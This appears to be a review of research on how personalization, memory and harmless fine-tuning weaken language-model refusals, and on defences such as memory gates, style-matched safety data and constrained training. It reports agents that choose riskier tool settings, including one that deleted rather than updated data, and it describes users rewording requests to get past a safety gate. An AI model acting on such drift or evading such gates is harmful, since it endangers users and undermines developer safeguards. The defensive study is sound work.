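The theory predicts that training barely moves the weights in safety-sensitive directions at first, then moves them faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, came close to testing this by tracking the weights of Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. They had defined "danger directions" from the weight changes in other copies of the model trained on harmful answers. Moving the original model along these directions made it steadily less safe.

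During the harmless training, the weights moved fastest along the danger directions at the start. This movement rose from 0 to 6.0 while the model's safety score, measured by a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.

Safety declines slowly and then suddenly collapses, which looks like a fourth-power curve, but the movement of the weights doesn't fit the usual explanation for that curve. If the path had started orthogonal to the danger directions and then curved towards them, movement along those directions should have sped up, but it slowed down. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the model can drift a certain amount without becoming unsafe, and fails once it leaves a safe region. A model with this safety margin would show the same slow start and sudden collapse whether the drift was curved or straight.

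This doesn't directly refute the theory, however, because their danger directions aren't the same as the theory's sharply curved directions. They also produced the danger directions with the same method used in the Dolly run, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Some of the shared movement may therefore reflect the method rather than harm. A direction obtained by training the model to copy refusals would be a useful control. Their safety direction doesn't serve this purpose because they trained it with a different method, which compares better and worse answers.

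### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that complies with a harmful request may still recognize the harm. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its existing recognition of harm to a refusal, and harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by disrupting that connection near the output.

Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its harmful-compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. In another copy that had first received extra safety training on 10,000 examples, the rate rose from 0% to 59.6%. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety made the increase smaller in most cases, but the rates still ended up between 53% and 71%. Picking data that looks unrelated to safety is therefore weak protection, at least when training changes every weight.

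To see what remained of the refusals, the researchers converted the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible first words. In the safe model, the scores for words that typically open a refusal overtook those for words of compliance in the late layers. After the harmless training, the scores for refusal words still rose, but those for compliance words rose earlier and further.

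They then copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the final state contains the results of every earlier layer, so copying it brings over nearly the whole decision. Changes in curvature give more specific evidence for the late layers. In one part of the final layer, curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

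Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-compliance rate back to 0% in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for one trained on 5,000. Relearning this quickly suggests that the model hadn't lost much of its ability to refuse. But the study's checks for side effects were mainly tests of knowledge and reading, which might not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests too.

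*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model can recognize its answer as harmful and still continue writing it. Researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and examined the model's activations there. The deeper into a harmful answer they inserted the marker, the more clearly the activations distinguished that answer from a harmless one.

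The routing account would explain why training can weaken refusals more than it reduces knowledge. After training on the 100 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance rose by 56 points, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 5. Llama's MMLU score fell by almost 14 points, though, so its refusals could have weakened partly because training damaged the model more generally.

LoRA protected both models at first. Llama's harmful-compliance rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000, while Qwen's rose only to 9.1%. A personal adapter that is safe after a user's first week might therefore become unsafe as the system keeps training it on new conversations, and a single test at launch would not detect this.

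### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answers.

The researchers also tested models without safety training. One of these, the base version of Llama 2, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This suggests the model could already continue a refusal without safety training, once the refusal had been started for it.

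*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that a refusal phrase also made fine-tuned models much safer. It treated this as evidence that their safety-related representations had survived, which is one argument for the routing account. But a model with no safety training responds to the phrase in much the same way, so the effect doesn't show that anything from safety training remains.

If safety depends on how a response opens, a change to the opening alone can make a model comply with many more harmful requests. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and always finishes one that it starts. Its harmful-compliance rate is 0.1%. If training raises the probability of starting to 0.3, the rate rises to 30%, although the model's behavior later in the answer stays the same.

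In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why safety training might concentrate on the opening of a refusal. Training pushes up the correct next token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. At *p* = 0.99, the push is only 1% of its maximum. Much of a refusal is predictable after "I cannot", so there is less left to learn. However, later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5 in the two base models they measured, so each would still get about half the maximum push, and a refusal has far more later tokens than early ones. The theory therefore explains why early tokens matter more, but it doesn't explain why later ones would barely matter.

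Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless training disrupts refusals because it also changes how the model begins its answers. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task data usually starts with the answer itself, so training changes the first tokens most, and this may also affect how refusals begin. Someone who wants no preamble, or a list that starts immediately with "1.", is asking for this kind of change. It could explain why rewriting answers as lists did so much damage in the experiment by He and colleagues.

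The damage also came early. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, then to only 25.5% after more than 600. Training on database queries raised it to 13.6% in ten steps and 14.9% by the end. So 86% to 90% of the increase came in the first ten steps, unlike the slow start in Qwen3-8B. A fourth-power law could fit these results only if its early phase ended within about ten steps. The two experiments used different models, data and training methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

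Qi and colleagues then tested whether limiting changes to the opening tokens of a response preserves safety. They modified training so that it changed a token's probability less once that probability had moved away from the original model's. One version applied this constraint strongly to the first five tokens and weakly to the rest, while another applied it weakly to every token.

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogue summaries | Database queries | Math | 100 harmful examples |
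|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Weak on every token | 3.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 86.2% |

(Harmful-compliance rates after training. The rate before training was 1.5%.)

Protecting the first five tokens made a very large difference for harmful data. For summaries and database queries, the weak constraint did almost as well, so these results don't show that the opening tokens are the cause. Both constrained versions also increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage would otherwise have occurred. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the constraint itself, but the gradual increase probably helped.

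The problem isn't universal either. Gemma-1.1-7B started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after ordinary training on the same three harmless datasets. Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026), citing the 2024 work, still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it also presents a design in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to answer. The effects of safety training then extend across the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

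### Experiments that could separate the explanations

These accounts can all be partly true. For example, training could follow a curved path into late-layer weights that determine the first word of an answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* measured internal states only at the position of the first word, so its measurements fit the first-words account about as well as the routing account.

Measuring safety after every early training step would test the fourth-power law. If the law holds, doubling the training time should multiply the safety loss by about 16. If training moves the model in the sensitive directions from the start, the factor should be about 4. Researchers would need to measure the probability of refusal, not just count refusals, because a model with a safety margin can keep refusing every request while that probability falls. A sudden change in the harmful-compliance rate would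 fit either law.

Coupling may also be easier to estimate than Springer and colleagues suggest. It depends on how the gradient changes as training begins, which researchers could approximate by computing the gradient, taking one tiny step and computing it again. They could then compress the difference in the same way as for the overlap score. If this estimate predicted harm under LoRA, where the overlap score failed, it would be strong evidence for the theory. If datasets with almost no coupling did just as much harm, the theory would be missing the main cause.

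To test the routing account, researchers could restore the original late-layer weights in a fine-tuned model and leave its earlier layers unchanged. Unlike copying the original model's final internal state, this wouldn't bring in what that model's earlier layers computed. If refusals fully returned, that would show that repairing the late layers is enough. If the model kept complying, changes in the earlier layers must matter too.

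The first-words account is the easiest to test with real preferences. Researchers could train one copy of a model for users who dislike opening pleasantries and another for users who dislike closing summaries, using the same questions and deleting about the same amount of text. If openings are the cause, the first copy should lose far more of its refusals, and leaving the first five tokens out of training should prevent most of the damage. Developers could then recognize some risky style preferences in advance by checking which part of the answer they change. If both copies lost their refusals equally, developers would learn little about a preference's risk from that check.

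## What does localized conflict imply for the design of defences?

If personalization conflicts with safety in only a few places, developers can guard those places and let users personalize the rest. But the conflict could lie in certain preferences, requests, pairings of a memory with a request, or directions in a model's weights. Each possibility suggests a different defence, and a defence built for one may not work for the others.

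### Listing what users may personalize

The simplest defense is a list of attributes that users can adjust freely, such as the one in Gârbacea's proposal for bounded personalization. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a similar distinction in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They think systems can often adapt tone, length, format and terminology safely, but want stronger consent and deletion rules for health information, political inferences and signs of vulnerability. A list takes almost no compute to run, and users can understand it. But it depends more than other defenses on conflict being localized, because a developer who approves "format" approves it for every request.

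One problem with a list of approved attributes is that it omits how each attribute is set. Training a model to write in lists weakens its refusals far more than a user's request for lists does, so a safer entry would approve bullet points only when they are set through the prompt on a particular model. The selective method of Movva and colleagues, which personalizes one chosen feature of a reward model, makes such narrow entries practical, but someone still has to choose the feature.

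The problem is bigger when a model acts as well as answers. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models memories of ordinary tastes, such as a dislike of waiting or a love of simplicity, then asked them for unrelated professional work. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks an agent to merge a large product catalog, and the agent chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a comprehensive one. With these memories, 38% to 83% of the safety-critical settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

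These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize the effect. The memories also often shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Real tools are vulnerable too. On a copy of a GitHub tool's interface, a taste for minimalism led GPT-5.2 to choose "delete" instead of "update".

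The preference "likes things simple" would pass almost any content check. Developers could apply it to written answers but stop it from affecting tool use, for example by locking risky settings or asking the user to confirm any action that is hard to undo.

Personality traits cause similar trouble. *PERSONA* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's personality, reports that existing safety training blocked openly harmful traits such as self-interest but failed to block riskier ones that sound milder, including "careless" and "inventive". Many people would list "inventive" as a harmless preference.

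### Switching personalization off for sensitive requests

If the conflict lies in certain requests, whatever the user prefers, a gate can switch off personalization for those requests. A classifier flags requests that look harmful, and the system then leaves memories out of the prompt, skips the user's adapter or sets a steering vector to zero. This works only if the personalization can be removed. PRISM-X also trained the shared weights on users' ratings, so removing one user's vectors wouldn't bring back the original model.

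Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. The gate catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800. Personalization raises compliance with harmful requests by 15 percentage points.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered with personalization | 200 | 10 |
| Extra harmful answers | 30 | 1.5 |
| Harmless requests that lose personalization | 0 | 196 |
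| All requests that lose personalization | 0 | 386 |

The gate removes 95% of the added harm and preserves personalization for 98% of harmless requests. It doesn't reduce the harmful answers that the model would have given anyway.

The calculation assumes that the ten missed requests are typical, but they are probably the best disguised. In experiments, Guo and colleagues found that memories increased compliance with harmful requests more when the requests were worded to fit the user's life. Such requests are probably also harder to detect. If personalization added 60 percentage points on the missed requests instead of 15, the gate would let through 6 extra harmful answers.

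A gate for harmful requests also doesn't stop a warm model from giving bad medical advice. Suppose the gate is widened to cover health, money and law, which account for 1,500 of the harmless requests, and it catches 95% of those. About 1,780 requests, or 18% of the total, then lose personalization. For many of these, knowing the user's circumstances makes the advice safer, as Wu and colleagues found. A better gate would switch off the warm tone for medical questions but keep the user's medical history.

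### Choosing which memories to admit

Researchers have tested finer gates of this kind on stored memories. A crude version admits only memories whose embeddings are similar enough to the request's. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested one on Pulipaka and colleagues' PersistBench. Inappropriate use of memories from unrelated parts of the user's life fell from 56.2% to 24.4%. But the share of cases in which models failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%, so the filter also removed much of the benefit of memory.

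Sorting the same memories under headings such as "health" and "finance" worked better. When the sorting model could also invent headings, inappropriate use fell by 8.8 points on average and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. The improvement is modest, but the method requires no change to the model and deletes no memories.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, MemGate, to identify which memories suit a request. They used 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one suitable and one unsuitable memory. MemGate takes the embeddings of a request and a memory, then shrinks the parts of the memory's embedding that make an unsuitable memory look relevant. The system ranks the memories by their new similarity scores and puts the highest-ranked ones in the prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini in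 OpenClaw, a personal agent.

| Type of failure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Using facts from an unrelated area | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Not using a helpful memory | – | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Choosing worse tool settings | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Sycophancy | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |

MemGate removed most of the harmful compliance that memory had added, and the model used helpful memories more often. It added about 0.1 seconds to a typical memory search. However, its published formula always admits a fixed number of memories, even when none suits the request.

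Sycophancy barely changed, and in tests by Hannoon and colleagues it stayed at around 95% however they arranged the memories. This is probably because a user's opinion about a topic is relevant to questions about that topic. A relevance filter would let the opinion through even when the model ought to disagree.

### Reminding the model not to excuse a request

Guo and colleagues proposed a defense that leaves every memory in place. Before the model answers, the system looks for retrieved memories that could make the request seem legitimate. If it finds any, it adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify something unsafe. This assumes that the conflict comes from particular pairings of a memory with a request, as their experiments with themed memories had suggested.

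The defense was tested on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. Usefulness was measured with LoCoMo, which tests how well a system answers questions about long previous conversations.

| Memory system | Harmful compliance, before and after | LoCoMo score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 |

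With the reminder, MemOS and MemU ended up below the 23.1% rate measured without memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It may make the model more cautious in general. Adding the same reminder to a model with no memories would test this. A set of harmless requests that sound suspicious would show whether the caution causes unnecessary refusals, which LoCoMo doesn't measure.

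With A-Mem, the defense improved safety less and lowered the LoCoMo score by almost a fifth. The rate of harmful answers about sexual content fell only from 44.5% to 42.4%. These rates can't be compared with MemGate's. Both papers used requests from the same benchmark, but GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 23.1% in one and 2.5% in the other, probably because the judges differed.

A reminder also works only if the model follows it. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones, the share of critical settings that changed for the worse fell from 50% to 33%, still above the 7% seen with neutral memories.

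### Adding safety data in the user's own style

The defenses for memory can't repair a model whose weights have changed. For training, Xiao and colleagues developed SafeStyle, a defense against harmful requests written in the style of the training data. They took 50 examples of harmful requests with safe answers, rewrote them in the user's style and mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples. If the user writes legal documents, the model is also trained on harmful requests for legal documents, so it learns to answer them safely despite the familiar format.

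The table compares SafeStyle with other defenses on the legal-document style, which did the most damage. Quality is the change in how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests in that style, adjusted for length.

| Defense during training | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-3B, quality | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
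| None | +70.5 | +29.1 | +56.7 | +19.7 |
| Safety examples in ordinary styles | +44.5 | +29.8 | +9.6 | +17.3 |
| Freezing layers linked to safety | +72.1 | +30.0 | +31.8 | +18.0 |
| Limiting changes to the first words of answers | +2.3 | +11.5 | −6.5 | +14.2 |
| SafeStyle | −6.4 | +29.7 | −8.6 | +16.4 |

(All figures are changes in points from the model before training.)

Matching the style made a very large difference for Qwen. Freezing layers did not help it, which suggests that training weakened refusals in another way. Limiting changes to the first words, the method of Qi and colleagues, protected both models but removed more than half of Qwen's improvement in quality.

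Matching safety examples to a user's style matters much less when the user has many styles. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on Dolly, which mixes many styles, harmful compliance fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle's matched examples, instead of rising by more than 40. A developer could therefore use ordinary safety examples for most users and reserve matched ones for those with a dominant style.

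It isn't clear how many safety examples a small personal dataset needs. Keeping the same proportion for a user with 200 conversations would mean adding one, which seems unlikely to be enough. Adding a fixed number in the tens is probably wiser, since 10 to 50 examples restored refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

SafeStyle also may not suit a user who keeps correcting unnecessary refusals, because the problem there is the subject matter rather than the style. The safety examples would need to use harmful requests that closely resemble the wrongly refused ones, so that the model learns to tell them apart.

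### Keeping weight updates away from safety directions

Projection assumes that safety depends on a limited set of directions in the weights. In the simplest version, a developer estimates these directions, removes the part of a user's update that lies along them, and gives the user the rest, which is at right angles to them.

A common way to estimate the directions is to subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of models for telecommunications, describes how two methods, SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE, use this difference. They compare each layer of an adapter with its projection onto the safety subspace, the set of all combinations of the estimated directions. If a layer differs too much from its projection, they treat it as unsafe and correct it.

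This approach is almost the reverse of deleting the overlap, because it treats a large overlap as a good sign. But overlap alone can't distinguish strengthening safety from removing it. A subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so an adapter that exactly undid the safety training would lie within the subspace and look very similar to its projection. Ordinary preferences are unlikely to produce such an adapter.

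SaLoRA, another method, keeps updates orthogonal to safety directions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that refused 82% of harmful requests. After harmless training, the model refused 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. Both rates are higher than before, so this training did no damage for SaLoRA to prevent. When 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, the model complied with 94% to 96% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and still complied with 84% to 88% with SaLoRA.

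Deleting part of an update can also delete some of what the user wanted. *CSULoRA* (2026) therefore shrinks the overlapping parts of a finished adapter instead of removing them. It reports much lower harmful compliance after adversarial training, while preserving most of the usefulness, but acknowledges that its safety directions may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other learning. Ponkshe and colleagues found such mixing in all five models they examined.

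*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, found that safety training with LoRA produced an update almost orthogonal to the model's main directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1. It concludes that developers can add safety as a detachable patch. But the comparison was with the directions the original model uses most, so a user's adapter could still overlap with the patch. Even an adapter that starts out orthogonal may not stay that way if training follows a curved path.

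### Applying one constraint to every update

A uniform constraint makes no assumption about where the conflict lies. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) frames safe fine-tuning as a constrained optimization problem, in which training improves the model on the new data while preserving its behavior on harmful prompts. For personalization, one way to write this is

minimize user loss(Δ), subject to *h*(*c*, Δ) ≤ *h*(*c*, 0) + *m* for every harm category *c*

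Here Δ is any adaptation, *h* is the harmful-compliance rate and *m* is the permitted margin. The user's preference affects only the loss, so the same limit applies whether the user wants bullet points or fewer refusals. If no adaptation within the limit fully satisfies the user, they get less than they asked for.

Developers can't enforce this exactly, because they can't measure *h* on every possible request. They can approximate it by adding safety data to all training, limiting how far the model moves from the original, and rejecting any update that fails a final test.

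Another approach is to learn the limit from users. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats safety as what all users agree on despite their other differences, and makes the penalty for violating it so large that no preference can outweigh it. This works only if users agree about safety. LMArena's voters preferred answers that engaged with harmful requests, so a limit learned from their votes could be wrong. For chatbots, the limit should probably come from the developer's rules.

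The main drawback of a strict constraint is that models can satisfy it by refusing. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on safety preferences. Its share of harmless answers rose from 46.7% to 90.4%, but its win rate for helpfulness fell from 50% to 35.9%. Training on both safety and helpfulness data gave 99.5% harmless answers and a 54.4% win rate, so much of the loss of helpfulness was avoidable. Huang and colleagues improved results further by rewriting prompts to combine both aims, which makes a standard refusal a poor answer.

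A uniform rule can also be too lax for some people. *SafeCRS* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, points out that a horror film may be fine for most users but harmful to someone with a history of trauma. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guardrail that works out safety criteria from each user's profile and applies them at several stages of an agent's work.

But a profile that can set safety rules can also weaken them, which is how a model came to treat a hobby such as hiking as a reason to comply with a harmful request. One solution is to let ordinary facts about a user make the rules stricter but never looser. A history of self-harm could then add a restriction, but a claim to be a chemist would not remove one without the kind of verification OpenAI and Anthropic use.

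### Testing a preference before approving it

Before adding a preference to a list, a developer should test it in every harm category with every method the product uses. The method matters even among adapters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that LoRA and a related method, IA3, each improved safety in six of 11 categories, while P-tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors, reduced safety in all 11. Only one difference between pairs of methods was statistically significant. The results also varied between base models, so approval for one model shouldn't carry over to another.

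A test that finds no harmful answers should still report an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 requests would find none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a test that finds none in 300 shows that the rate is probably below 1%. With eight categories and three methods there are 24 results, and to be 95% confident in all of them at once, the bound for each must rise to about 2%.

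When the model already answers some requests harmfully, the test has to detect a change. The number of requests needed on each side of the comparison is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the preference. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests.

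A full test would compare five versions of the model: one without the preference, one prompted with it, one steered towards it, one trained on it and one trained on neutral data. The last separates the effect of the preference from the effect of training. Testing a single preference across eight categories would take 9,120 different harmful requests, and so 45,600 answers from the five versions. Generating the answers is affordable, but the benchmark from Guo and colleagues has only 750 requests and the pool from Xiao and colleagues has 2,134, so neither could reliably detect a doubling from 2% to 4% in every category.

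Tests of the same versions should include medical questions and questions with false premises as well as harmful requests, to check accuracy and warnings. They should also include pairs of similar requests that call for different responses, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. For example, summarizing a user's own document is fine, but summarizing one full of someone else's private data may not be. Such pairs reveal both missed risks and needless refusals.

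Ten on-or-off preferences allow 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination is impractical. A developer could test the combinations that many users choose, and also test all the approved preferences together at their strongest settings. Passing the second test wouldn't guarantee that every smaller combination is safe, because some effects may cancel out when all the preferences are active.

Adapters multiply the problem because each user has a different one. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called PER-PCS that assembles a user's adapter from pieces of other people's, so pieces that each passed a safety check could combine into an unsafe adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a network that generates an adapter directly from a user's profile, with no training for that user. SafeStyle would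 then have no personal training set to add examples to, and the developer would have to build safety into the network itself.

No known study has measured refusals across a large population of real users' adapters, but a developer could do this by sampling. If the developer tested 300 randomly chosen adapters and none failed, probably fewer than 1% of all adapters would fail. With a million users, that could still mean almost 10,000 unsafe adapters. The developer would also need to repeat the test as the adapters kept learning.

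### Matching and layering defenses

The right defense depends on what causes the problem.

| Cause | Suitable defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted preference with a small effect, such as lists | Attribute list, limited to a tested method and model | Untested combinations |
| Memory that makes a harmful request look innocent | Memory gate and a reminder | Disguised requests |
| Training on one dominant style | SafeStyle | The user's style changes |
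| Training on requests the model used to refuse | Uniform constraint, with closely matched harmful examples | Unnecessary refusals |
| Warm tone that reduces accuracy | Accuracy tests, and a neutral tone for medical questions | Errors on other subjects |
| Tastes that change an agent's settings | Fixed settings and confirmation | Users who confirm without reading |

Projection isn't in the table because no evidence yet shows that it is clearly the best choice for any preference. It may be useful as an extra precaution for adapters.

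A developer rarely knows every cause in advance, so there is reason to combine a gate with a uniform constraint. Suppose that, in the example with 10,000 requests, the constraint reduces the effect of personalization from 15 points to 3. The table gives the number of extra harmful answers if the gate works as expected and if it catches only half of the harmful requests because people have found new ways to word them.

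| Defense | Gate catches 95% | Gate catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Gate only | 1.5 | 15 |
| Constraint only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0.3 | 3 |

The constraint matters most when the gate fails. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a system classifies a risky request as ordinary, its safeguards may never activate, so the constraint shouldn't depend on the gate's classifier. The gate also lets the developer use a looser constraint. A strict one can make personalization worse on all 10,000 requests, while the gate affects only 386.

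These benefits depend on the two defenses failing on different requests. If the constraint had no effect on the ten requests that the gate missed, the combination would still let through 1.5 extra harmful answers, the same as the gate alone. Developers should therefore test the constraint on requests that get past the gate.

Switching off all personalization at once also lets users tell when the gate has fired. A user who always gets bullet points will notice when an answer arrives in plain paragraphs, and someone with bad intentions can then reword the request until the bullets return. The system could avoid this by dropping the memories and the adapter but still asking for bullet points in the prompt, which has only a small measured effect on refusals.
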